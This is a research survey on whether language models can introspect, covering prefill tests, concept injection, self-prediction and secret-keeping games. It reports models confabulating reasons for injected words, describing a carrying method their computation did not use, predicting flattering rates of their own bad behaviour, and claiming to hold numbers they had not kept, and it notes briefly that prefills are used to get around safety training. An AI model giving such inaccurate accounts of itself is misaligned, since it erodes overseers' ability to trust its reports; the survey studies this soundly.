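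## Asking a model whether it meant to say a word

An experimenter can write the beginning of a chat model's reply, called a prefill, and let the model continue. In the next message, the experimenter can ask the model whether it meant to say the prefilled words.

Lindsey tried this on nine Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1. He then altered the hidden states from before the inserted word to see whether the models' answers depended on them.

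### Disowning a word

In each trial, Lindsey asked a model to read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," and immediately give the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

That answer alone reveals little, since anyone reading the exchange can see that "bread" is an odd response to a crooked painting. The question also suggests an excuse, and developers train these models to resist prefills because people use prefills to get around safety training.

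Lindsey therefore steered the models by adding the activation pattern of a known concept, a method he calls concept injection. To get the pattern for "bread", he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded its hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other words. He then added this pattern at the tokens of the sentence about the painting, which comes before the inserted word, without changing the visible text.

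Across 50 random pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4.1 now disowned the word significantly less often. When it accepted "bread" as its own, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case the reason was so strange that the model took it back. The drop in disowning was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and smaller in many of the other models.

Lindsey also injected the concept of a random other word, to check whether just any disturbance would have the same effect. He measured the drop in each model's rate of disowning the word against whichever was lower, the rate without injection or the rate with the wrong concept. The concept had to match the word and had to be there before it. When he injected the right concept only at the follow-up question, Opus 4.1 did not become similarly willing to accept the word.

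### A check against an earlier state

A model could decide whether it meant a word by working out from the text what it would have said, or by retrieving what it had been about to say. The text was identical with and without the injection, so a judgement based on the text alone should not have changed. The answers did change, which suggests that Opus 4.1 compares the word with something it computed earlier. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads make this comparison.

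The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the layers. It didn't change the sentence's hidden states in the layers below that point, so the model still had an intact record of the words. In a related test with the same kind of injection, all nine models scored well above chance both at repeating the sentence and at naming the injected concept.

But the result could also arise if the injection made the sentence seem partly about bread. Lindsey injected the concept at the sentence, whereas the model's prediction of its reply forms later, at the last token before the reply. If the model worked out its answer afresh from the altered representation of the sentence, "bread" would still fit as a reply, even if the model could repeat the sentence word for word. So the experiment is good evidence that the answer depends on hidden states from before the word, but weaker evidence that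 the model stored a choice of word and checked against it. Lindsey accepts that there is a spectrum between the two.

The Lund researchers changed only the word that speakers heard themselves say, whereas Lindsey's injection leaves the word alone and changes something like the model's intention. The Lund participants could therefore be wrong about which word they had said. The model had the word in its input, so it could only be wrong about whether it had meant to say it.

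### Prefill tests on other models

No one seems to have published a repeat of Lindsey's injection test on another company's models. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *From Simulation to Enaction*, using Llama-3.1-70B. They paired open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They told the model to answer the request and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

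When they started the answer to the open request with "Haggis is", the model usually reported a prefill. They then replaced the stored keys and values for the open request with those for the haggis request. They could do this after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict, so the hidden states for the answer were unchanged. In the five subject areas where the model reliably detected short prefills, it had given "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

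The swap also worked in the other direction. When the model had freely chosen a food and the researchers swapped in the stored state from the haggis request, it wrongly reported a prefill. The researchers could produce this error in all eight subject areas, though the timing of the swap mattered in some.

This experiment has an advantage over concept injection because the substituted states come from a real prompt. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the swap as giving the model a stored intention to write about haggis. But the stored state of a request also contains the request. After the swap, a model that only looked back at the user's request would find a request to describe haggis, and "Haggis is" would be the obvious way to begin. Lindsey's test with "bread" is better on this point because the original sentence remained available in the lower layers.

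Newer models can sometimes recognise prefills in less contrived settings. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games. When a model's answer was stable, the researchers inserted text arguing for the opposite answer. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these prefills, depending on where the inserted text appeared, and never flagged its own text. It detected far more of them when given more explicit instructions or room to reason.

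Wang and colleagues did not alter any hidden states, so their results can't show whether the models remembered an intention. Some of the cues were visible in the text. Models were more likely to flag a passage if its style didn't match theirs. A mismatch with their preferences mainly made them return to their usual answer, often without saying that anything was wrong. Some models were also more likely to claim transcripts of programming work as their own when the attempt had succeeded than when it had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all such transcripts, including most of its own successes. So a model that says it didn't write something can be judging the text's quality or style.

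### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey's best-known test does not use a prefill. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its neural network and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, named the concept correctly, and reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept. Lindsey's internality criterion requires this last condition.

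At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other publicly released Claude models did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, none of these models claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the response denied any injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Strong injections could make a model talk about nothing but the concept or produce garbled text.

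An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this with 20 unrelated questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. In another version, he invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing. The model could then mention the concept without claiming to have detected it, but it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

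The ability depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

### Detection without identification

Noticing an injection and naming the concept may require different abilities. Once a model has said yes, the injected pattern pushes it to name the concept anyway. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, examined this in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. The highest rates they found at any layer, counting only coherent responses, were:

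| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model reported an injection when there was none, although there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "sea" for "ocean".

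Two further results support the separation. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often if they had used the later layers. Wrong guesses also appeared earlier, about 12 words into the response, while right ones took 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. The model seems to detect something unusual, then either guess or be pushed gradually towards the injected word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain their own behaviour.

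A tendency to say yes accounts for some of the detections. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at the layers where it distinguished between the two, it sometimes made absurd claims. In one setting, 29% of its coherent responses said it felt as though it had hands. It made these claims less often than it reported injections, so the tendency to say yes explains only part of the result at those layers.

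This account doesn't explain Lindsey's prefill result, because a model that registered only *some* disturbance would be no more likely to accept "bread" after an injection of "bread" than after an injection of another word. The prefill test also worked at a different layer from the detection test, which worked best about two-thirds of the way up the model. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models use separate mechanisms for the two tasks. We may therefore learn little about how models judge their own intentions from studying how they detect injections.

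### How a disturbance becomes a report

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to trace how Gemma3-27B detects an injected concept. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates various features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gate features, allowing a "yes" answer. Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

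Macar and colleagues also found that the ability comes from the training that follows next-token prediction. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. But later training can also hide the ability, so a model that denies noticing an injection may still have detected it. When the researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

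In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, published a stricter test that needs no other model to judge the answers. They gave the model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected token or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not take hints from its own text. Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, the results were:

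| Model | Found the injected token | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among ten positions would be right 10% of the time. A general tendency to say yes can't produce these results, because it wouldn't help the model name the right token. But the figures overstate how well models detect concepts in general, since Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary tests. The results also depended heavily on the labels: when these were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

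To find out how the models do this, Zou and colleagues swapped the outputs of individual attention heads between runs with and without an injection. They identified sets of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, 3% to 4% of all heads, that influence *whether* the model reports a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine *which* token it names. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to a different token, the models most often named that token, though Gemma did so less consistently.

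They then combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one token with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models usually named the token from the router heads' run. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models reported a position less often, even if the router heads supplied one. A model can therefore have enough information about a disturbance to answer correctly and still answer "none".

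This is the most detailed account so far of how a change in a model's hidden states leads to a report of that change. But the model's task was to locate an injected disturbance, so the account does not show how a model would report a word choice that arose without injection.

### Whether the model is reporting an intention

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may be detecting anything unusual in their hidden states or in the text. They added a condition in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, which could detect injections, often classified these prompts as injections too.

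At first the models had no way to report a strange prompt, so "injection" may have been the closest answer. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, for changes to the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Neither model reliably distinguished an altered hidden state from an odd prompt. Singh and colleagues think that introspection in the strong sense requires a separate process that monitors the model's other computations, and that behaviour alone can't show that such a process exists.

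One of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments suggests that their two models don't report an injection simply because something in the text is strange. The model's acknowledgement of the instructions was prefilled as "Bread." instead of "Ok.", but without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect one. When the same concept was injected, the prefilled word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. These results don't refute Singh and colleagues, because the models were different and the oddity was milder than a prompt about obsession.

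Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can also be introspection, because noticing an internal change is introspective if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. For questions about planning, this dispute matters less than whether a model's report changes with its intention when the text stays the same. Lindsey's prefill test addresses that directly.

Injected states are unnatural, which is a more serious problem for that test. Models never encounter concept injection in training, and Lindsey acknowledges that the results may not hold under normal conditions. An injected pattern may also have meanings other than the intended one. The haggis experiment avoids injected states, but it changes the request along with any intention.

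A sceptic could also say that models disown "bread" just because it is improbable in context. Improbability given the visible text can't be the whole explanation, since the injection changed the answer without changing the text. But Lindsey thinks the model is estimating how likely the word was given its earlier hidden states, so he and the sceptic disagree only about where the estimate comes from. Asvin G. and Lindsey provide some evidence that a simple signal of surprise is not enough to explain the answer. They had found directions in Llama's hidden states that track how unexpected each token is. When they applied only the part of their swap along these and related directions, the answer did not change, while the rest of the swap had the full effect.

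Even if a model checks a word against a stored expectation, that expectation may not be a plan. In Lindsey's test the reply was a single word, so the model didn't need to represent a later word or write toward it. To test reports about a plan, researchers could prefill the second line of a couplet, change the planned rhyme at the line break, and ask whether the model had meant to end the line that way.

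The haggis experiment comes closer to planning, because the choice of a food governs the whole answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey had the chat and base versions of Llama answer each open request 50 times, and the chat version settled on the same subject much more consistently. Its predictions of later words also became less certain when a prefill forced it onto another subject. They conclude that the chat version commits to a subject before writing the first word. That may be right, but a model that strongly favors one food would also name it nearly every time if it chose the food only when it reached the name.

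## Asking a model to predict its own answer

A model that has a plan and can report it should predict its own output better than an outsider can. Researchers can test this without access to hidden states by asking the model for a prediction and then letting it write, but choosing a fair outsider for the comparison is hard.

### Two models trained on the same record

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) introduced what has become the standard test. They asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were given a prompt such as the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also asked whether its reply would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money.

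They asked for a property of the reply, such as its second letter, because a model asked for the reply itself could ignore the word "suppose" and answer the prompt. They also did not let the model reason in writing, because a model that first writes "Fuji" can read the second letter off its own text.

Without training, the models predicted their own answers poorly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 32.6% of the time, about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task that were not in the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4%.

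Another model might have learned just as much from the same examples. To check, they trained a second model on the first model's behaviour and compared the two:

| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | Another model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers better than the other did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. But GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points over the other models that predicted it.

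The trained models could also partly predict the replies they were less likely to give. Suppose that a model, when asked to name an animal, writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicts itself accurately, it should give "a" a 70% chance of being the second character of its reply. The training examples contained only each model's most likely reply, but on one such task training still cut Llama's average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, had an error of 21.3 when predicting Llama's replies.

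In a last experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so its predictions were not based only on what it had learned about its old behaviour.

### Longer replies

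The trained models failed on questions that required looking further ahead. GPT-4o predicted the third word of its reply no better than if it had always guessed the most common answer. Models also struggled to name the main character of a story they would write.

These failures are more relevant to planning than the successes, because the successful tasks often required only a single word, number or letter in reply. The model only had to anticipate the next token or two, which it can do without a plan.

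The models may still have had a plan when they failed. A model normally computes its third word over several rounds, so when it has to name that word at once, it can succeed only if it has already chosen the word or can work it out in far fewer steps. It might also have a plan that it can't report. As noted earlier, probes can predict some properties of a whole response from the prompt, and *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that probes can predict the remaining length of a reply from a model's hidden states.

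Lindsey mentions a related study by Laine and colleagues, in which models had to predict which of two rules they would follow when both applied equally well. All of them did only slightly better than chance. The task resembles the choice between "rabbit" and "habit", where the prompt allows either word and only the model's own preference can decide between them.

### A game that rewards anticipation

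Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested self-prediction without asking the model to state a prediction. Suppose a model answered B to a multiple-choice question. In a new conversation, it is shown the same question with its old answer blanked out, told (sometimes falsely) that the answer was wrong, and asked to choose a different one. To avoid B, the model has to work out that it would have answered B.

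Models often change their answers just because the wording around a question has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, which told the model that its response had been lost and asked it to choose again. If c is the share of answers that change in the game and n the share that change in the neutral version, the score is

(c − n) / (1 − n)

A model that always avoided its old answer would score 1. Many recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

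A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, choosing something implausible, or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for these strategies in the models that reveal their token probabilities. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had scores on both sets of questions that none of these strategies could explain. When GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it usually moved to the option it had ranked second. It did so 57% of the time on science questions and 71% on factual ones, according to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the game. A random choice among the other three options would land on the second-ranked one 33% of the time.

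A model told that its answer was wrong could also assume that it had chosen the most tempting option and take the next best. Any test-taker could do the same for a stranger whose answer was wrong. Researchers could test whether self-knowledge adds anything by having a second model play the game in the first one's place.

The models also changed their answers more often when they had been unsure of them, whereas a model that predicts itself well should find it easiest to avoid an old answer it had been sure of. Ackerman suggests that the models simulate themselves differently from how people do, if they do so at all.

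In a companion game, models could answer a question themselves or pass it to a teammate. Many passed more often on questions they had previously got wrong, even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, though the correlation never exceeded 0.3. Models that did well in this game did not always do well at avoiding their old answers. Ackerman compares this to having a word on the tip of the tongue.

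### Naming a later word without writing the reply

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked ten models more directly about upcoming words. They gave the models creative writing requests and told them to predict part of their reply, such as the second word, without reasoning first. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the models for the task. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

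These scores are high for open-ended writing but hard to interpret. The paper gives the range of word positions as one to ten in one place and one to three in another, and reports a single score for all of them. For the first word, a model can succeed by starting to answer the request, the shortcut that Binder and colleagues avoided by asking for a property of the answer. Only separate scores for the second and later words would show whether the models can predict beyond their next word.

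Naphade and colleagues also had models predict each other. Averaged over this task and three others, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is modest evidence that models have an advantage in predicting themselves without special training, but it doesn't show that the advantage holds for upcoming words in particular.

One of the other tasks looked much further ahead. The models read an ethical dilemma with two possible actions and had to predict, without reasoning, how likely they would be to favour each action after reasoning at length. To compare these forecasts with the eventual answers, the researchers used a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities q is from another, p:

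KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its eventual answers than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour before they reason.

However, the request for a forecast described a detailed, step-by-step process, which might have made the model weigh the dilemma more carefully. The researchers' analysis of Qwen3-32B gives some support to this explanation. When the model made a forecast, it spread its attention more widely over the text in one late layer. Copying this attention pattern into a run that asked for an immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. The researchers suggest that wider attention leads to a broader analysis. That would mean the model was considering the dilemma afresh rather than retrieving a conclusion.

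### When the outsider is nearly identical

The outside models in Binder and colleagues' study were very different from the models they had to predict. This matters because a model that uses its own answer as its guess for another model's answer will do best when the two models are similar, and it is most similar to itself. It could therefore predict itself better than any outside model could, without special access to its own states.

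Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some of them were near-twins, versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. The researchers first measured which of two sentences, one grammatical and one not, a model found more probable:

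Δdirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated a similar score from the probabilities of its possible answers. If a model can introspect on its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

Models' answers were somewhat closer to the probabilities of similar models than to those of dissimilar ones, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. On the grammar questions, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. In a second experiment, models chose which of two words better continued a passage. The passages were Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, and the result was the same for all four kinds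 of text.

This weakens the case for privileged access in Binder and colleagues' results, since a model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama did. It doesn't refute those results, because Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train their models to predict themselves. They also asked which sentence or word was better, not which one the model was more likely to write. A model's judgment of good English could differ from what it tends to write, as a person's can.

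### Forecasting behaviour instead of words

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would behave in certain ways. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for each subject. The model had to predict these rates. Across nine such tests and 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately), they calculated the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

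| What the predictor saw | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | An outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | not tested |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | not tested |

The analyst, another model called Claude Sonnet 4, predicted the models better than they predicted themselves from the same record, so having produced the record gave them no advantage. Asking about capable AI agents in general also worked at least as well as asking a model about itself.

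The average of several other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behaviour better than that model's own predictions did, with a correlation of 0.35. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because averaging removes some of the individual errors. A fairer test is to compare each model's predictions with its own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. Those correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, so the predictions were hardly more accurate about the model that made them.

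The models' behaviour differed widely on some tests, so knowing about itself in particular could in principle have improved a model's predictions. But asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' approach of training models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour covered by the training, but the training changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. The improvement did not extend broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

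These results are weak evidence about whether models can report a planned word. Blandfort and Pawar point out that the answer to a single prompt can be present in the computation that produces it. But how often a model gives in across hundreds of conversations is not represented in any one of them, so the model may have no record of it to read. Similarly, people may know what they are about to say without knowing how often they interrupt others.

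### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) returned to single replies and asked the harder question of whether a model understands its own behaviour well enough to predict how changes to the prompt would affect it. They looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and tested which changes removed it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

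They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to make these predictions, each about itself and about the other, using 23,944 examples per model. On nearly 1,500 new cases for each model, the other model's predictions were as good as its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation, did about as well as both.

An earlier study found a self-prediction advantage in the same two models when the only change was to remove a hint about the answer. But Binder and colleagues found no advantage on a hint task with larger models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may take more training to appear in varied tasks because both models first have to learn how the target generally behaves.

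Their question is also harder to answer by simulation than the one Binder and colleagues asked. The model would have to work out a long reply to the altered prompt and compare it with the reply it had already written. It could fail at this and still predict its next few words correctly.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports an advantage on a different task, in which observers read a model's explanation of its answer and then predicted the model's behaviour in related cases. The model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The other models were again quite different from the one being predicted, so the comparison doesn't answer the question that Song, Mahowald and Hu raised about near-twins.

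### Computing the answer again

The standard test has a more basic limitation as evidence about plans, because the model has no plan to inspect when it gets the question. When Binder and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the second letter of what it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it was not about to write "Fuji", so it had to work out the continuation and then find the letter. People also work out an answer and report it when asked how they would answer a question they have never considered.

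Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate their replies this way, and their other results fit the idea. A model whose behaviour has changed would predict the new behaviour because it computes the answer with its new weights. It could also estimate roughly how likely its alternatives are, since ordinary next-token prediction already produces those probabilities. And it would have difficulty predicting the third word, because it would have to simulate the first two without writing them.

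Success at self-prediction still shows that a model can compute a reply without writing it and use the result for another purpose, such as finding a letter. Singh and colleagues accept that a model simulating itself could have privileged access, but they deny that this shows it monitors its own states. They compare self-simulation to judging the sentiment of a text, which also uses the model's hidden states but which nobody would call introspection. Lindsey similarly thinks that models predict themselves better than others can, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of how they process text.

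Whether simulation counts as privileged access also depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. The outsiders in Binder and colleagues' experiments could study the target's past answers but could not run it. An outsider who can run the target can give it the prompt and read the reply. Song, Lederman and colleagues would therefore not count simulation as introspection if running the model takes no more computation than the model uses to predict its own answer.

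To distinguish a stored plan from a fresh computation, researchers would have to make the two disagree. Changing the prompt would change both, but researchers could instead replace "rabbit" with "green" in the model's hidden states at the line break of the carrot couplet, then ask for the second letter of the word that will end the next line. An answer of "a" would suggest that the model had worked out the rhyme again from the text, while "r" would suggest that its answer depended on the altered state. None of the self-prediction studies described here ran such a test.

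For most practical purposes, running a model is simpler than asking it to predict its answer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models mostly failed to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation. The researchers then let the models ask a fresh copy of themselves, which gave the actual decision.

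## Asking a model how it produced its text

When a user asks a chat model how it arrived at an answer, it usually gives a fluent explanation. Checking that explanation requires separate evidence about what the model computed, which researchers have for a simple sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to add 36 and 59 and traced its answer with an attribution graph, as they did for the carrot couplet. The graph showed two parallel paths. In one, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

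The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph does contain a step for 6 and 9, but it has a rough estimate where the school method has a carried digit. The researchers also traced the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same features, so being asked in words had not made Claude switch to the school method.

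The last-digit feature is also active in lists of references, where a model can work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number and the year it was founded. When the researchers replaced it in one such list with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which confirms what the last-digit feature does.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns each skill. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way makes correct sums more probable, and here it produced the two paths. The model learns to explain addition by imitating its training text, in which people usually describe carrying. Training doesn't compare the explanation with the computation. If Claude added by carrying, it would probably give the same explanation, which would then be accurate but still not grounded in Lindsey's sense.

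This account is plausible, but a single sum can't establish it. Claude may have taken the question as a request to justify the answer. Someone who adds by rounding might write out the school method if a teacher asked how they got 95.

### How to write a poem about elephants

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model wrote six rhyming lines, followed by a six-step account that ran from brainstorming to revision. The account included jotting down phrases, picturing a family of elephants on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. The model could not have read anything aloud, and it wrote no reasoning or drafts before it replied.

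Other steps may have counterparts in the model. "Brainstorming" might correspond to the activation of features for elephants, and choosing a rhyme scheme to writing the first rhyme, which made further rhymes more likely. Comşa and Shanahan still don't accept the description as introspection, because by far the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating human writers.

The study of Gemini didn't examine the model's hidden states, so it could assess only how plausible Gemini's description of its writing process was. A model that plans its rhymes, as Claude did with "rabbit", could correctly say that it started from the rhyme while only repeating what a poet might say. It would be introspecting only if it gave a different description when it had improvised instead.

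Their second case includes a causal link between the state and the report. When they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes it discussed body temperature. They then had it write a sentence about elephants and use that sentence to judge whether its temperature was low or high. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the answer, and that is enough to meet their lightweight definition.

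However, anyone can read the sentence, and in the test by Song and colleagues described earlier, neither the model that wrote it nor other models beat chance. The subject of the sentence affected the answers, as did the requested style. Three of the four models answered "high" more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs, creatures from a video game, than after writing about elephants. Comşa and Shanahan were illustrating a concept and made no claim about accuracy, but these results suggest that the causal link they describe is too weak to make the reports useful.

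Comşa and Shanahan also point out a problem with asking a model about its earlier replies. A different model given the same conversation would answer as if it had written those replies. They therefore asked for the text and the report in a single reply. This helps, but the prefill experiments show that a model can also continue a reply that someone else began.

### Claims to have a word in mind

A person who hosts a game of hangman chooses a word and remembers it. Chat models asked to host also claim to have chosen a word. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue that this claim can't stay true for long in a standard chat. Many chat systems delete a model's hidden reasoning after each reply, so on the next turn the model receives only the visible conversation. Suppose both "jazz" and "fuzz" fit the conversation so far. If nothing in the model's input records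 which word it chose, its next reply will have the same probabilities either way, so it can't reliably match the choice.

This proof holds when the visible text leaves the choice open. But a model could settle on a word that follows from the text, for example by always arriving at "jazz" after a certain opening. It could then recover the same word on every turn without writing it. The planned "rabbit" similarly depended on the first line of the couplet and appeared nowhere in the text. Experiments are needed to show whether models keep a secret in this way.

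Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025. The instruction was to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a fixed reply confirming that the model had done so, they asked whether the number was 1. In separate conversations they asked about each of the other numbers, with 200 trials per number. If a model has one number in mind and answers honestly, its probabilities of answering "yes" must satisfy

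P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the models, the sum was below 0.05, meaning they answered "no" to nearly every number. "No" is probably the right answer to any single guess, so these models seem to have judged each guess by its plausibility.

Three models had sums within 0.2 of 1, but this doesn't show that they had chosen a number. One of them, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, had a sum of 1.09 for numbers up to 10, but 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. With numbers up to 10, it answered "yes" to 7 in about 60% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. It seems to have favoured 7 without having chosen it. The text before the question was the same every time, so if the model had settled on a number from that text, it should have consistently said "yes" to that number and "no" to the rest.

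Baldelli and colleagues tested the hangman claim by copying a game after four turns into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, using words that all fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the others. They ran 50 games with each of four open reasoning models:

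| | Games passed |
|---|---|
| Reasoning deleted after each turn | 2% to 12% |
| Reasoning kept | 82% to 98% |

The models could therefore stick to a word when they had a private record of it. But without one, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words, while its smaller version tended to reject them all, including the one it had revealed.

ChatGPT's voice mode still had this problem in November 2026, when Kocakir and Ugurdag played five guessing games with it for *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026). It had to choose a five-digit number and, after each guess, report how many digits were correct and in the right place, and how many were correct but in the wrong place. In every game, it claimed to have chosen a number but contradicted itself, first between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end, it either named a number that conflicted with most of its answers or replied that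 it had forgotten the number.

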